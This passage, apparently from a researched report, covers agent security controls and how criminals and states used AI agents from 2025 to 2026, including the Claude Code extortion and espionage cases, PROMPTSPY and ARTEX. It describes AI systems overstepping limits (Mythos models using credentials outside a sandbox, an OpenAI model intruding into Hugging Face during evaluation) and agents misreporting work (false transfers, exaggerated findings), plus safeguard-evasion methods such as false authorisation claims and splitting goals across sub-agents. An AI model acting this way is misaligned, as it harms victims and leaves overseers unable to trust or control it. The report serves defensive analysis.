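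With a lead, someone had a reason to test the whole program. The document did not increase testing, but it seems to have made each programmer more cautious. The results cover only Claude models. The tasks also forced a choice between two stated goals, so a team that put the budget first was still following part of its instructions. Developers can copy the remedy easily, but like the rest of a profile, it works only if the model follows it.

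### Limits on what an agent can do

The basic principle for the action module is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. Wibowo and Polyzos noted that many agents instead run with all of their user's permissions.

An allowlist blocks every tool, recipient or internet address that is not on it. It is stronger than a warning. The agents in *From Storage to Steering* used risky tools despite the warnings in the tool descriptions, but they could not have used a tool that the harness had left out.

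Spending limits need a running total. An assistant that may pay up to 200 euros at a time could still make fifty payments of 190 euros, or 9,500 euros in all. A harness can combine these limits by carrying out an action $a_t$ only if

$$\text{tool}(a_t) \in T \;\;\text{and}\;\; \text{recipient}(a_t) \in L \;\;\text{and}\;\; \sum_{i<t} \text{cost}(a_i) + \text{cost}(a_t) \le B,$$

where $T$ is the set of tools for the task, $L$ is the list of approved recipients, $B$ is the budget and the sum covers the actions already carried out. None of these checks requires the model's cooperation. They also cannot tell whether a permitted payment is a sensible one. An agent with false information could still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

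Developers usually run an agent's shell in a sandbox, but a sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the sandbox contains the password to a company's database, a command run there can use that password wherever the network rules allow. Passwords therefore belong outside the sandbox, where a separate program can use them on the agent's behalf for approved requests.

Agents sometimes exceed their limits even when no attacker is involved. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. At a rate like 3.1%, an agent would still do this many times over thousands of tasks, so the improvement does not justify weakening the sandbox.

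### Approvals and logs

The harness can wait for a person's approval before taking actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a stranger or deleting an archive. This is useful only if the person reads the request. Motwani cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser security warnings, which found that the rates at which people clicked through varied widely and were sometimes high. Mitchell and colleagues argue that repeated requests from agents wear down the attention that approval depends on. Browser warnings are only a rough guide to how people treat agents' requests, since a person who has just asked for a payment has more reason to expect a request to confirm it.

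Motwani simulated the effect of careless approval. With Llama 4 Maverick and enforced labels, no attack succeeded when the user refused every bad request, but 15.3% succeeded when the user approved half of them. The other rules had already stopped most of the attacks, leaving mainly those that supplied a missing detail. These attacks made up a third of the planted items, so approving half of them would give a success rate of about 17%, close to the measured rate. With Claude and Gemini, no attack succeeded however careless the user was, because those models prompted for the missing detail and never proposed the planted one.

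Users are therefore likely to give better answers if an agent asks for approval less often. An agent can search files and write drafts without asking, and ask only before payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. The request should show the exact action and the source of each important detail. Unlike "Continue?", a request such as "Pay 4,000 euros to an account from yesterday's email" lets the user check the amount and where the account details came from.

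Logs record what the agent read, which tools it called, what happened and who approved it. Without them, an operator may be unable to tell what a hostile document influenced or which payments to reverse. The agent should not have permission to edit its own log, since a hijacked agent could remove the evidence. Logs do not prevent harm on their own, so a person or an automatic alarm has to check them before the damage becomes permanent.

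### Controls by module

Every control in the table depends on the operator wanting it switched on. The interface and planning rows draw on the tests of prompt-injection filters and CaMeL.

| Module | Threat | Control | Best evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Hostile instructions in outside text | A second model removes suspicious text | No attacks succeeded in one AgentDojo test with GPT-4o | Attackers can adapt their wording |
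| Planning | Outside text changes the plan | CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything | No attacks succeeded in its developers' test | It blocks some harmless tasks and cannot detect false information |
| Memory | A planted entry causes a later action | Provenance labels that the harness enforces | Motwani: no attacks succeeded on five models, 5% on a sixth | The attacks did not adapt, and the user was simulated |
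| Memory | Plain false statements | Ranking by source | Karunanidhi: it restores accuracy if the right evidence comes from trusted sources | It can shut out useful evidence |
| Memory | Hostile entries that people discover late | Source records and rollback | Motwani: no planted items remained after withdrawal of their sources | Good memories may disappear too |
| Profile | Tampered instruction files and skills | Signing, review and no permission to edit | Dash and colleagues show the need: Hermes saved skills without inspection | A signed skill can be harmful, and reviewers miss things |
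| Profile | Nobody in a team takes responsibility | A safety lead and a safety specification | Srinivasan and colleagues: sepsis teams returned to the level of single agents | Tested only on Claude, and the model has to cooperate |
| Action | An agent exceeds its task, hijacked or not | Least privilege, allowlists, spending limits and sandboxes | Mythos 5.2 still reached outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, which shows the need | Permitted actions can still do harm |
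| Action | Irreversible mistakes | Approval by a person, with logs | Motwani: no attacks succeeded if the simulated user refused every bad request | People may approve without reading |

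## Criminals and states adopt agents, 2025 to September 2026

Controls inside an agent work only if its operator is willing to keep them in place. But by the middle of 2025, criminals and state-linked groups were operating agents too, often the same products that programmers use. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and Google, which can observe how people use their models, and from servers that attackers left exposed to the internet.

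Attackers mostly use models as other people do, and the May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists research and troubleshooting as their most common uses. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to make attack tools. Someone who gets a model to write malware and then runs the malware by hand is not using an agent, but in two cases that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Code itself worked inside the victims' networks.

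### Data extortion with Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money not to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The operator wrote the agent's profile in a CLAUDE.md file, as programmers normally do. The file contained a false claim that the work was authorised security testing under support contracts, preferred methods, and rules for choosing targets. The harness loads this file in every session, so the false claim accompanied every request. Anthropic also published a simulated session summary in which the operator had switched off confirmations, much as ChaosGPT's user did with continuous mode.

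Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways to company networks and found vulnerable ones. Inside the networks it collected passwords and copied files. It then read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes that quoted exact figures and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. For at least one victim it drew up a "profit plan" with alternatives in case the organisation refused, such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors. The demands ranged from \$75,000 to \$500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic puts some above \$500,000 in its summary. Anthropic gives no total for what the victims paid.

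Anthropic has described the agent's share of this work in two ways. Jacob Klein, the head of its threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later the company wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop" and directed the operation. Both can be true if the agent took part in every stage while a person told it what to do next, but readers could easily take "end-to-end" to mean that the agent ran unattended.

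### Espionage against about 30 organisations

The second case involved less human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. MITRE has added the campaign to its catalogue and describes the attacker more cautiously, as a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

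The group connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source security tools through MCP servers. The group's harness split each attack into small jobs and gave them to sub-agents. The operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and each job looked legitimate by itself. A sub-agent might receive only a list of passwords to check. The real goal $g$ never entered that sub-agent's context, so the model had little reason to refuse.

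People made the decisions at a few fixed points.

| Stage | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Very little | Chose the target and set up the cover story |
| Exploring | Mapped services and possible weaknesses, at several targets at once | Nothing in most cases |
| Breaking in | Found a flaw, then wrote and tested an exploit | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
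| Moving through the network | Tested stolen passwords and recorded what each one opened | Approved the use of the passwords |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Wrote a full record of the attack | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the volume and speed of the requests, which at peak reached several operations per second, but it does not define what counts as a unit of work. Its two worked examples suggest an even smaller human share when measured by time. In one, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Even the slowest person paired with the fastest agent would account for only

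$$\frac{10}{60 + 10} \approx 14\%$$

of the total. Neither measure tells us who was in control. The people picked the targets and could stop each attack before it became more serious, and one approval to break in may matter more than a thousand scans.

The agent recorded in text files the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and how far the attack had got. An operation could therefore resume after several days or pass from one operator to another.

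Claude also made things up and often exaggerated its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Part of that obstacle looks temporary, because an agent can test a password by trying it, just as a coding agent runs its tests, though it has no equally simple way to check whether a document is secret.

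### How strong the evidence is

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In the espionage report, Anthropic names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses or malware samples, that other companies could look for in their own logs. It says it shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, and victims may well have wanted to stay anonymous. But readers have to trust Anthropic for both the 80% to 90% figure and the link to China, and Anthropic sells AI to defenders and recommends it to them in the same report.

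The complaint came up again when Anthropic published more cases in September 2026. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who objected that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. The comment identifies a weakness in the evidence, although it was anonymous and not an expert review. Anthropic also sees only what passes through Claude, so it may miss whatever the attackers did by hand or with other models.

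Some details make Anthropic's reports more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would be unlikely to stress that a simple cover story worked on Claude and that it invented passwords. There is also evidence from outside the AI companies that criminals use these products. The DFIR Report (2026) describes a server that an attacker left exposed, which held files from a large operation that broke into many organisations and collected their passwords. The files showed that the operator used Claude Code and OpenClaw every day to fix problems, coordinate the work and improve the system for collecting data. This evidence makes Anthropic's two cases easier to believe because it comes from the attacker's own files, though it doesn't confirm either case.

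### Fraud and influence operations

Anthropic's August 2025 report also covers fraud by North Korea, which places workers in remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false identities and uses their wages to fund its weapons programmes. Anthropic found workers who used Claude to invent a career history, tailor applications, prepare for interviews and then do the job. They also asked it basic questions, such as how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant.

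Most of the requests were for ordinary programming. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, scripts and general programming 26%, interview preparation 10% and server software 3%. A model that judged each request separately would have almost no reason to refuse, because the harm came from who was asking and where the wages went. The FBI estimates that these schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but they began before Claude existed, and the estimate does not show how much AI added.

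Anthropic concludes that AI has removed a bottleneck for North Korea, which previously had to train such workers for years. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the fraud itself. Anthropic inferred from the workers' questions that they could not do the job alone, but people ask a model about what they do not know, so their questions are weaker evidence of what they can do without the model.

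These workers mostly used Claude as an adviser and passed its answers on to their employers themselves. In another case from the same report, Claude worked more like an agent. A member of a Russian-language hacking forum used MCP to connect Claude to files that malware had copied from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited each site, and built a profile that could help a criminal choose whom to target and how. A shop could use the same setup to study its own customers.

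Influence operations show less evidence of agents. Google's May 2026 report describes Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that combined real videos of journalists with new footage and, probably, AI copies of their voices. The campaign had been imitating news organisations for years, and the closely matched voices made its fakes more convincing. Google also found people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using AI to produce articles, political satire and posters. It had not seen the material they made with Gemini in circulation, and judged that none of it had given them a breakthrough. In these examples, people still ran the campaigns and used AI to produce material for them.

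### PROMPTSPY

A few attackers have built agents from scratch. The security company ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones that uses Google's Gemini model to operate the screen. Google's analysis of it follows the familiar modules closely:

1. The program reads the layout of the phone's screen as text, including where each button is.
2. It combines this with a profile that gives the model a harmless-sounding role, and with rules meant to keep the model from inventing things. It adds the goal from a separate part of the program.
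3. It sends all of this over the internet to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model.
4. The model replies in a fixed format with a type of gesture and a position on the screen, and the program performs the tap or swipe.

Researchers first found the program using the model to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, which helps it keep running. A fixed script of taps would fail on a phone with a different layout, but a model can work out from the description where to tap.

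Google suspects that the designers intended the program for other jobs too, because they kept the goal separate instead of writing it into the profile, which allows the same program to be given different goals. Google infers this from the code, not from observed attacks. It disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, and found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

### Hexstrike with Graphiti, and the Recon server

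PROMPTSPY needs little memory because most of the information it uses is on the screen. An attack on a company's network requires more, as PentestGPT had shown. Google reports that a suspected China-linked actor used Hexstrike, a program that lets a model run security tools, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The actor added memory with Graphiti, the knowledge graph that Yang and colleagues tested for memory poisoning.

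Graphiti records links, such as the one between a server and the program running on it, along with when each fact was true. Suppose a scan on Monday finds an outdated program on a server, and a scan on Thursday finds that the owner has updated it. The graph can keep both facts with their dates, so the agent can skip a flaw that no longer exists. According to Google, the agent used this graph of the target to decide which tool to run next. The actor also used Strix, a program in which several agents look for flaws and check them. Google describes the scanning and checking but does not report a successful break-in.

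The attacker's agent is as vulnerable to memory poisoning as any other agent. A decoy server like those of Pasquini and colleagues could in principle fill the graph with false facts, which the agent would then use in later stages of the attack.

Google later found another attacker's control server exposed to the internet. According to CyberInsider, it ran a system called Recon, and its folders held an instruction file called AGENTS.md, a knowledge file, a memory folder and a folder for OpenClaw. Apart from a file on researching vulnerabilities, the names resembled those in an ordinary personal assistant's setup. The system later appeared as a finished dashboard that could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen passwords and access keys, including keys to AI services. Such testing would also filter out the kind of false passwords that had troubled the operators of the espionage campaign.

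| Module | PROMPTSPY | Hexstrike with Graphiti | Recon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Screen layout turned into text | Results of scans | Reconnaissance data and stolen keys |
| Profile | A harmless-sounding role and fixed rules | None reported | AGENTS.md |
| Memory | None reported | Graphiti | A knowledge file and a memory folder |
| Planning | The model picks the next gesture | The model picks the next tool | Instructions for researching flaws |
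| Action | Taps and swipes | Security tools | Sorting and testing stolen keys |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, suffered an attack that looked like the work of a criminal with a very capable agent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then gained wider access, collected passwords and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole intrusion through thousands of separate actions. The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

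Hugging Face used its own agents to examine a log of more than 17,000 events, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. As far as Hugging Face could tell, no safeguards had blocked the attacker.

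The company did not know which model the attacker had used. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had happened "during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). No criminal or state was involved. The incident does not fit the definition of operator misuse either, since OpenAI had not wanted the harm, and nobody has reported that an outsider hijacked the agent. It was a much more serious version of what Claude Mythos 5 did when it used files from outside its sandbox.

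The episode is a reason for caution about attribution in the other cases, because Hugging Face had the complete log of the attacker's actions and still could not tell from it who was behind them.

### A credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud account. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, reports that the attacker then took less than six hours to plan, build and run an operation that compromised thousands of passwords and access keys belonging to other organisations. This campaign worried Google more than any other in 2026, although it used no new hacking technique.

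The attacker built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The agents followed text files that described how to scan for weak systems and what to collect. They fixed problems and carried on without waiting for a person. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the traffic came from the first victim's network addresses, which made it look legitimate.

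The campaign's six-hour duration is more alarming than the number of credentials stolen, since criminals have stolen passwords in bulk for many years. A security team that reviews its alerts once a day could miss the whole campaign. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News that criminals will "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

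Speed like this also changes which skills an attacker needs. In September 2026, CyberScoop reports, Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals. It based this partly on a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. In its study of the 832 banned accounts, Anthropic found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration means getting models and tools to work together, which is largely the work of building a harness. If that is right, attackers still need some skill, but one that many programmers now practise at work. However, Anthropic chose its September cases because they were unusual, and WDBO reports that the company said they "aren't typical misuse".

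In September, Google said that it had not yet observed attackers using a fully autonomous system to discover and exploit zero-day flaws in real targets. SiliconANGLE reported more broadly that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines. The narrower version fits the evidence better, because large parts of the attack in the six-hour campaign ran without a person.

Attackers had used AI to help develop a new exploit and to run a campaign autonomously, but in separate cases. In May, Google had reported that a criminal group had an exploit for a zero-day flaw in a popular server management tool. The exploit let an intruder who already had a password skip the second login check. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the code, partly because the code included textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up. But people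 had planned the attack, and Google worked with the tool's maker to disrupt it, possibly before anyone used the exploit. The six-hour campaign was autonomous but relied on known methods. A China-linked espionage group had also used Gemini to try to design an agent that would explore networks by itself, but Google shut down its accounts before the group had a working system.

Google's assessment lasted about ten weeks. On November 16 it published its next report under the title *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

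## ARTEX, a testing tool used for intrusions, July to December 2026

When Google published that report, attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program, for about three months. Google describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to "autonomous multi-agent frameworks", and ARTEX is the best known of these. Its developer released it for authorised penetration tests, but intruders run the same code as security testers. Some intruders left their ARTEX records open to the internet, so there is better evidence of how they used it than in most earlier cases.

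### A harness without a model

A Chinese security engineer who goes by Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in July 2026. Microsoft and the security company Check Point both describe it as a tool in which several agents plan a test, run security tools and record what they find, with little human involvement. ARTEX contains no language model, so operators connect it to models of their choice, using their own accounts with the suppliers. The most detailed description of its parts, myITforum's *ARTEX Explained*, matches this outline, but the article is unsigned, so its finer details are less certain.

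The operator opens a web page, called a console, and types a goal in plain language, such as testing one web application. Specialised agents divide the goal into smaller tasks and carry them out with ordinary tools, including a network scanner and an automated browser. They store their results in a database as two linked graphs:

- The asset graph holds lasting facts about the target, such as its servers, the programs on them, any passwords the agents have found, and how all of these are connected.
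- The exploration graph belongs to a single task. It holds the goal, the steps the agents intend to take, their observations and findings, and hints.

Suppose the tester who checked forty servers for outdated software had used ARTEX. The asset graph would show the servers, their software versions, and that the staff had patched the mail server. The exploration graph would contain the goal, the plan to check the mail server more precisely, and the five servers that needed updates. For next year's test, the agents could keep the asset graph and start a new exploration graph.

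Like PentestGPT's task tree, the graphs help the agents keep track of a long test. ARTEX separates facts about the target from the plan, so an agent can abandon a failed plan without losing what it learned. The graphs are stored outside any model's context, so several agents can use the same findings. These features help an intruder as much as a tester, and the intruder only has to enter a victim's address as the target.

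### The South Korean breaches

ARTEX attracted little attention at first. According to myITforum, it received about 1,500 to 2,000 stars on GitHub within weeks, far fewer than Auto-GPT had in its first week. But attackers were using it by August.

An attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. The breaches exposed customers' personal data and credit card information, and some attacks caused outages. myITforum puts the number of people affected at roughly 67,000.

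CrowdStrike, a US security company, found the attacker's server and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), open folders on the server held ARTEX settings, Claude Code session histories and Claude memory files. Investigators linked the server to the attacks with high confidence because the targets in these records overlapped with those in earlier reports of the breaches. The records showed no specific plan for making money.

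It is unclear whether any Anthropic model took part in the attacks, although several headlines linked them to Claude. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a Chinese model. The attacker also used Claude Code, a harness that can run other companies' models, and at least some of those sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny notes that the original report does not identify the model behind the remaining sessions.

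The attacker's identity is also uncertain. CrowdStrike found personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province (AsiaOne, *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks*, 2026), but it could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026).

On October 8, the day after CrowdStrike's report, Autumn-27 removed the code from GitHub. In a statement, the developer described ARTEX as a tool for learning, research and organisations testing their own systems, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and announced that there would be no further public versions. By then other people had copies. Someone posted an English translation on GitHub the same day, and in November Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing the program, as reported in *‘The Code Is Already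 Copied Everywhere’*.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

Two weeks after the withdrawal, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) described a much larger campaign. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, its name for a group aligned with the Chinese state that has been stealing data since 2021. The group had been using ARTEX since September against hundreds of organisations in industries including defence, energy, finance, law and semiconductors.

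Its most serious attack went through ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other organisations' computers. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies data out of Microsoft 365, so its customers had given the service standing access to their accounts. Whoever controlled the service's identity could use that access without guessing any customer's password. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, gives the sequence:

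1. For four days ending on October 14, the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. More than 151,000 attempts failed, and the effort was ultimately unsuccessful.
2. The next day it turned to ConnectWise. It gained control of several of the company's application identities and used them to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 environments.
3. In some of these environments, the agents went further. They explored the directory of users, changed groups and privileged roles, and added credentials that would let the group return later.
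4. On October 17 ConnectWise temporarily shut down services. It began restoring them in phases on October 21, the day Microsoft published its report.

Microsoft connected the attack to Storm-0940 because the network addresses that ConnectWise had published matched those in Microsoft's own investigations, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. China's foreign ministry had earlier denied any knowledge of the South Korean incidents.

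Microsoft's most quoted claim is that ARTEX let the group "reach more than 2,250 tenants", trying to sign in 2,900 times a minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft 365. Reaching a tenant does not mean breaking into it, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* refers more precisely to attempted sign-ins. Microsoft did not say how many customers were compromised, and it cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the group accessed or stole data.

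The speed needs similar care. Kapko reports 2,900 a minute both for the ConnectWise attack and as the peak rate of the failed password guessing. During the guessing, at least, the group worked at that rate only briefly, because at full speed all 151,000 failures would have taken less than an hour:

$$\frac{151{,}000}{2{,}900} \approx 52 \text{ minutes}$$

The attempts averaged about 26 a minute over the four days, and most failed. Greig quotes Microsoft's finding that nearly 98% of the responses indicated a locked account, and 48 accounts each received more than 1,000 failed attempts. A person watching the results might have stopped much sooner.

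In several attacks, the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. Microsoft says most of the targeting failed but does not report how many attempts succeeded, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. The three-hour figure describes some of the quickest intrusions, not a typical one.

Groups other than Storm-0940 also adopted ARTEX. Microsoft found several attackers from different regions using it, and on October 29 CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described another espionage campaign that combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. Security companies name groups independently, so Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA may be the same group.

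In November the FBI issued an advisory describing how attackers used ARTEX to automate intrusions "at machine speed". Lazzaroni (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that CERT-EU, which handles computer security for the EU's institutions, also published an alert.

### Thousands of consoles

On November 5, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that were hosting or had previously hosted an ARTEX console. Of these, 1,608 were live and publicly accessible during the study. Others were probably running behind firewalls, where an outside scan could not find them.

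The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports a much higher later count of 8,427 exposed consoles, which researchers found in scans from June 1 to November 24. They could recognise a console by its browser icon, which is the same in every version, including renamed copies. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August. After the developer withdrew the code, this rose to between 900 and 1,300 a week, and 7,596 of the 8,427 first appeared after the withdrawal. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the study.

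Neither count shows how many criminals use ARTEX. The Hacker News notes that many consoles belong to researchers and red teams (groups that attack an organisation's systems with its permission), but it gives no figure for their share. News coverage in October and November probably also led many people to install ARTEX out of curiosity or to study how to detect it.

The later count is by network address, so a console that moves to a new server is counted twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less, although 1,458 lasted at least thirty days. The short-lived ones could belong to attackers changing servers, testers who rented a server for one job, or people who tried the program and lost interest. Of the consoles with a readable title, 80% had a Chinese interface and 19% an English one, which shows the version people installed rather than where they live.

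An investigator needs to know an operator's goals and targets to distinguish a tester from an intruder. Finding a console does not reveal what its operator typed into it, but a few operators exposed this information too.

### What the attacks cost and what they yielded

Check Point found ten consoles whose owners had accidentally left the whole database open. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the databases showed the operators' instructions, the models they used and the steps the agents took. Most of the campaigns were opportunistic attempts to make money. The targets included cryptocurrency services, gambling sites and unofficial sellers of certificates for installing iPhone apps from outside Apple's store.

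*36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) gives Check Point's figures for three campaigns. The last column shows the estimated model costs divided by the number of usable results.

| Campaign | Length | Model costs | What the agents obtained | What was usable | Cost per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone app certificates, ten sellers | About two weeks | \$700–1,500 | More than 300 certificates | 3 | About \$230–500 |
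| Game accounts, 13 websites | Five days | \$180–360 | More than 190,000 logins | About 6,000 | 3–6 cents |
| Cryptocurrency, 292 targets | Four days | Not given | No money | Nothing | No usable result |

The certificate campaign used 36 billion tokens, so each million cost only two to four cents. At that price, the 167.5 million tokens of the cryptocurrency campaign would have cost about \$3 to \$7. These sums cover only the models, not servers or the operator's time. Whether the operator made a profit also depends on what a buyer would pay for a previously stolen game account.

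The number of items stolen is therefore a poor measure of success. About 1% of the certificates worked. A sample check found that roughly 3.3% of the game account logins were still valid, and the figure of 6,000 is an estimate from that sample. A cheap attack can still be worthwhile at these rates, because an operator who pays 3 to 6 cents per working account can afford to discard the rest. The owners of the 13 websites have to deal with the break-in however little of the stolen data works.

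In the cryptocurrency campaign, some agents falsely reported that they had transferred money. They had sent a request to a service, received a reply that looked positive, and taken it as proof. The operator's wallet remained empty. Checking the wallet's balance could have caught the mistake, just as a simple check could have caught the false passwords in the 2025 espionage campaign.

In the same campaign, while looking for a way into a wallet holding about \$600,000, the agents found access keys that another service had left exposed. They used the keys to overwrite some files at a company that distributes iPhone apps, which could have let the attacker replace the apps that the company's users install. The owners restored the original file, and Check Point recorded no theft. According to Gibson, the agents found and used this route on their own.

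ARTEX is also easy to fool. Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* that researchers at Baldur, a Danish security company, set up a decoy that made ARTEX attack the computer it was running on. They then planted text that got it to run a program that gave them control of that computer. ARTEX does not run in a sandbox, so the program could reach everything else on the machine. Pasquini and colleagues described this kind of counterattack in 2024. The counterattack works on an authorised tester's computer as well as a criminal's.

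### How much the agents did alone

Accounts of the ConnectWise attack differ in how much of it they attribute to AI. Microsoft emphasises agents that work around the clock and try several routes at once, and Google's November report also stresses autonomous systems. The security company Huntress describes the attack in *AI, Scripts, Operator* as "scripted tooling, steered by an operator", though it considers its data consistent with Microsoft's account.

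Both descriptions can be true because an agent can make many sign-in attempts without calling its model for each one. With one tool call, it can start a short program that makes thousands of attempts at fixed intervals. The victim's logs would show a scripted pattern even though an agent had started the script. A rate of 2,900 attempts a minute is not evidence of autonomy either, because an ordinary password-guessing program can work at that speed without a model, and calling a model for every guess would slow it down.

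It is unclear whether a person or an agent decided what to do between one script and the next. For example, the attack moved on to ConnectWise after the password guessing failed. An agent may have proposed this, or a person may have looked at the failures and typed a new goal. Microsoft's description of ARTEX as needing little human interaction refers to the tool's capabilities, so it does not establish how much this group directed it.

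An investigator could tell whether a person or the model made each important decision, such as picking a target or moving to a new system, by checking the operator's records. These would need to include every message the operator typed, the model's replies, the tool calls and any approvals, all with times. Records from victims' systems are not enough, because they show actions but not the instructions behind them. The company supplying the model might also have much of what the operator's records contain, since the harness sends the context with every call.

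Check Point had such records for its ten consoles, and they support the claim of autonomy for those operators. After setting a goal, the operators mostly asked how the work was going or whether a target had fallen, and occasionally changed the priorities. In the cryptocurrency campaign, 292 objectives led to 400,791 agent messages without another instruction from the operator, or

$$\frac{400{,}791}{292} \approx 1{,}373$$

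messages per objective. A message is not a decision, and many may have been routine reports between agents, so the number says little about the quality of the work. But the absence of further instructions is direct evidence that nobody was guiding the agents step by step. It is stronger than Anthropic's estimate for the 2025 espionage campaign, which depended on how the company counted tactical work.

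The finding may not apply to Storm-0940. Ten operators who forgot to protect their own databases are unlikely to be typical. A criminal trying hundreds of targets also loses little if the agents fail, while an espionage group hiding inside a defence company has more reason to leave a few critical decisions to people, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did. The session histories CrowdStrike found could help establish how much people directed the agents in the South Korean attacks. For ConnectWise, the safest conclusion is that agents did part of the work and a person directed at least some of it.

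### Faster attacks with old methods

Many security experts regard ARTEX as a faster way to carry out familiar attacks. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike and Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian told ABC News that it exploits weaknesses that hackers have used for years, according to KJLH's *What is ARTEX*. The cases support this view. Storm-0940 already guessed passwords, exploited applications exposed to the internet and added its own credentials to cloud applications before it adopted ARTEX. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) concludes that the change was in the pace of the group's attacks. The agents in the certificate campaign also relied on weak passwords and flaws in web applications.

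ARTEX also makes these methods available to more people. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such tools lower the skill an attacker needs, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) says people with minimal computer skills can use ARTEX. Check Point's records fit this, since an operator could state a goal and wait. But the records do not show how skilled the operators were, and an expert might give equally short instructions to save time.

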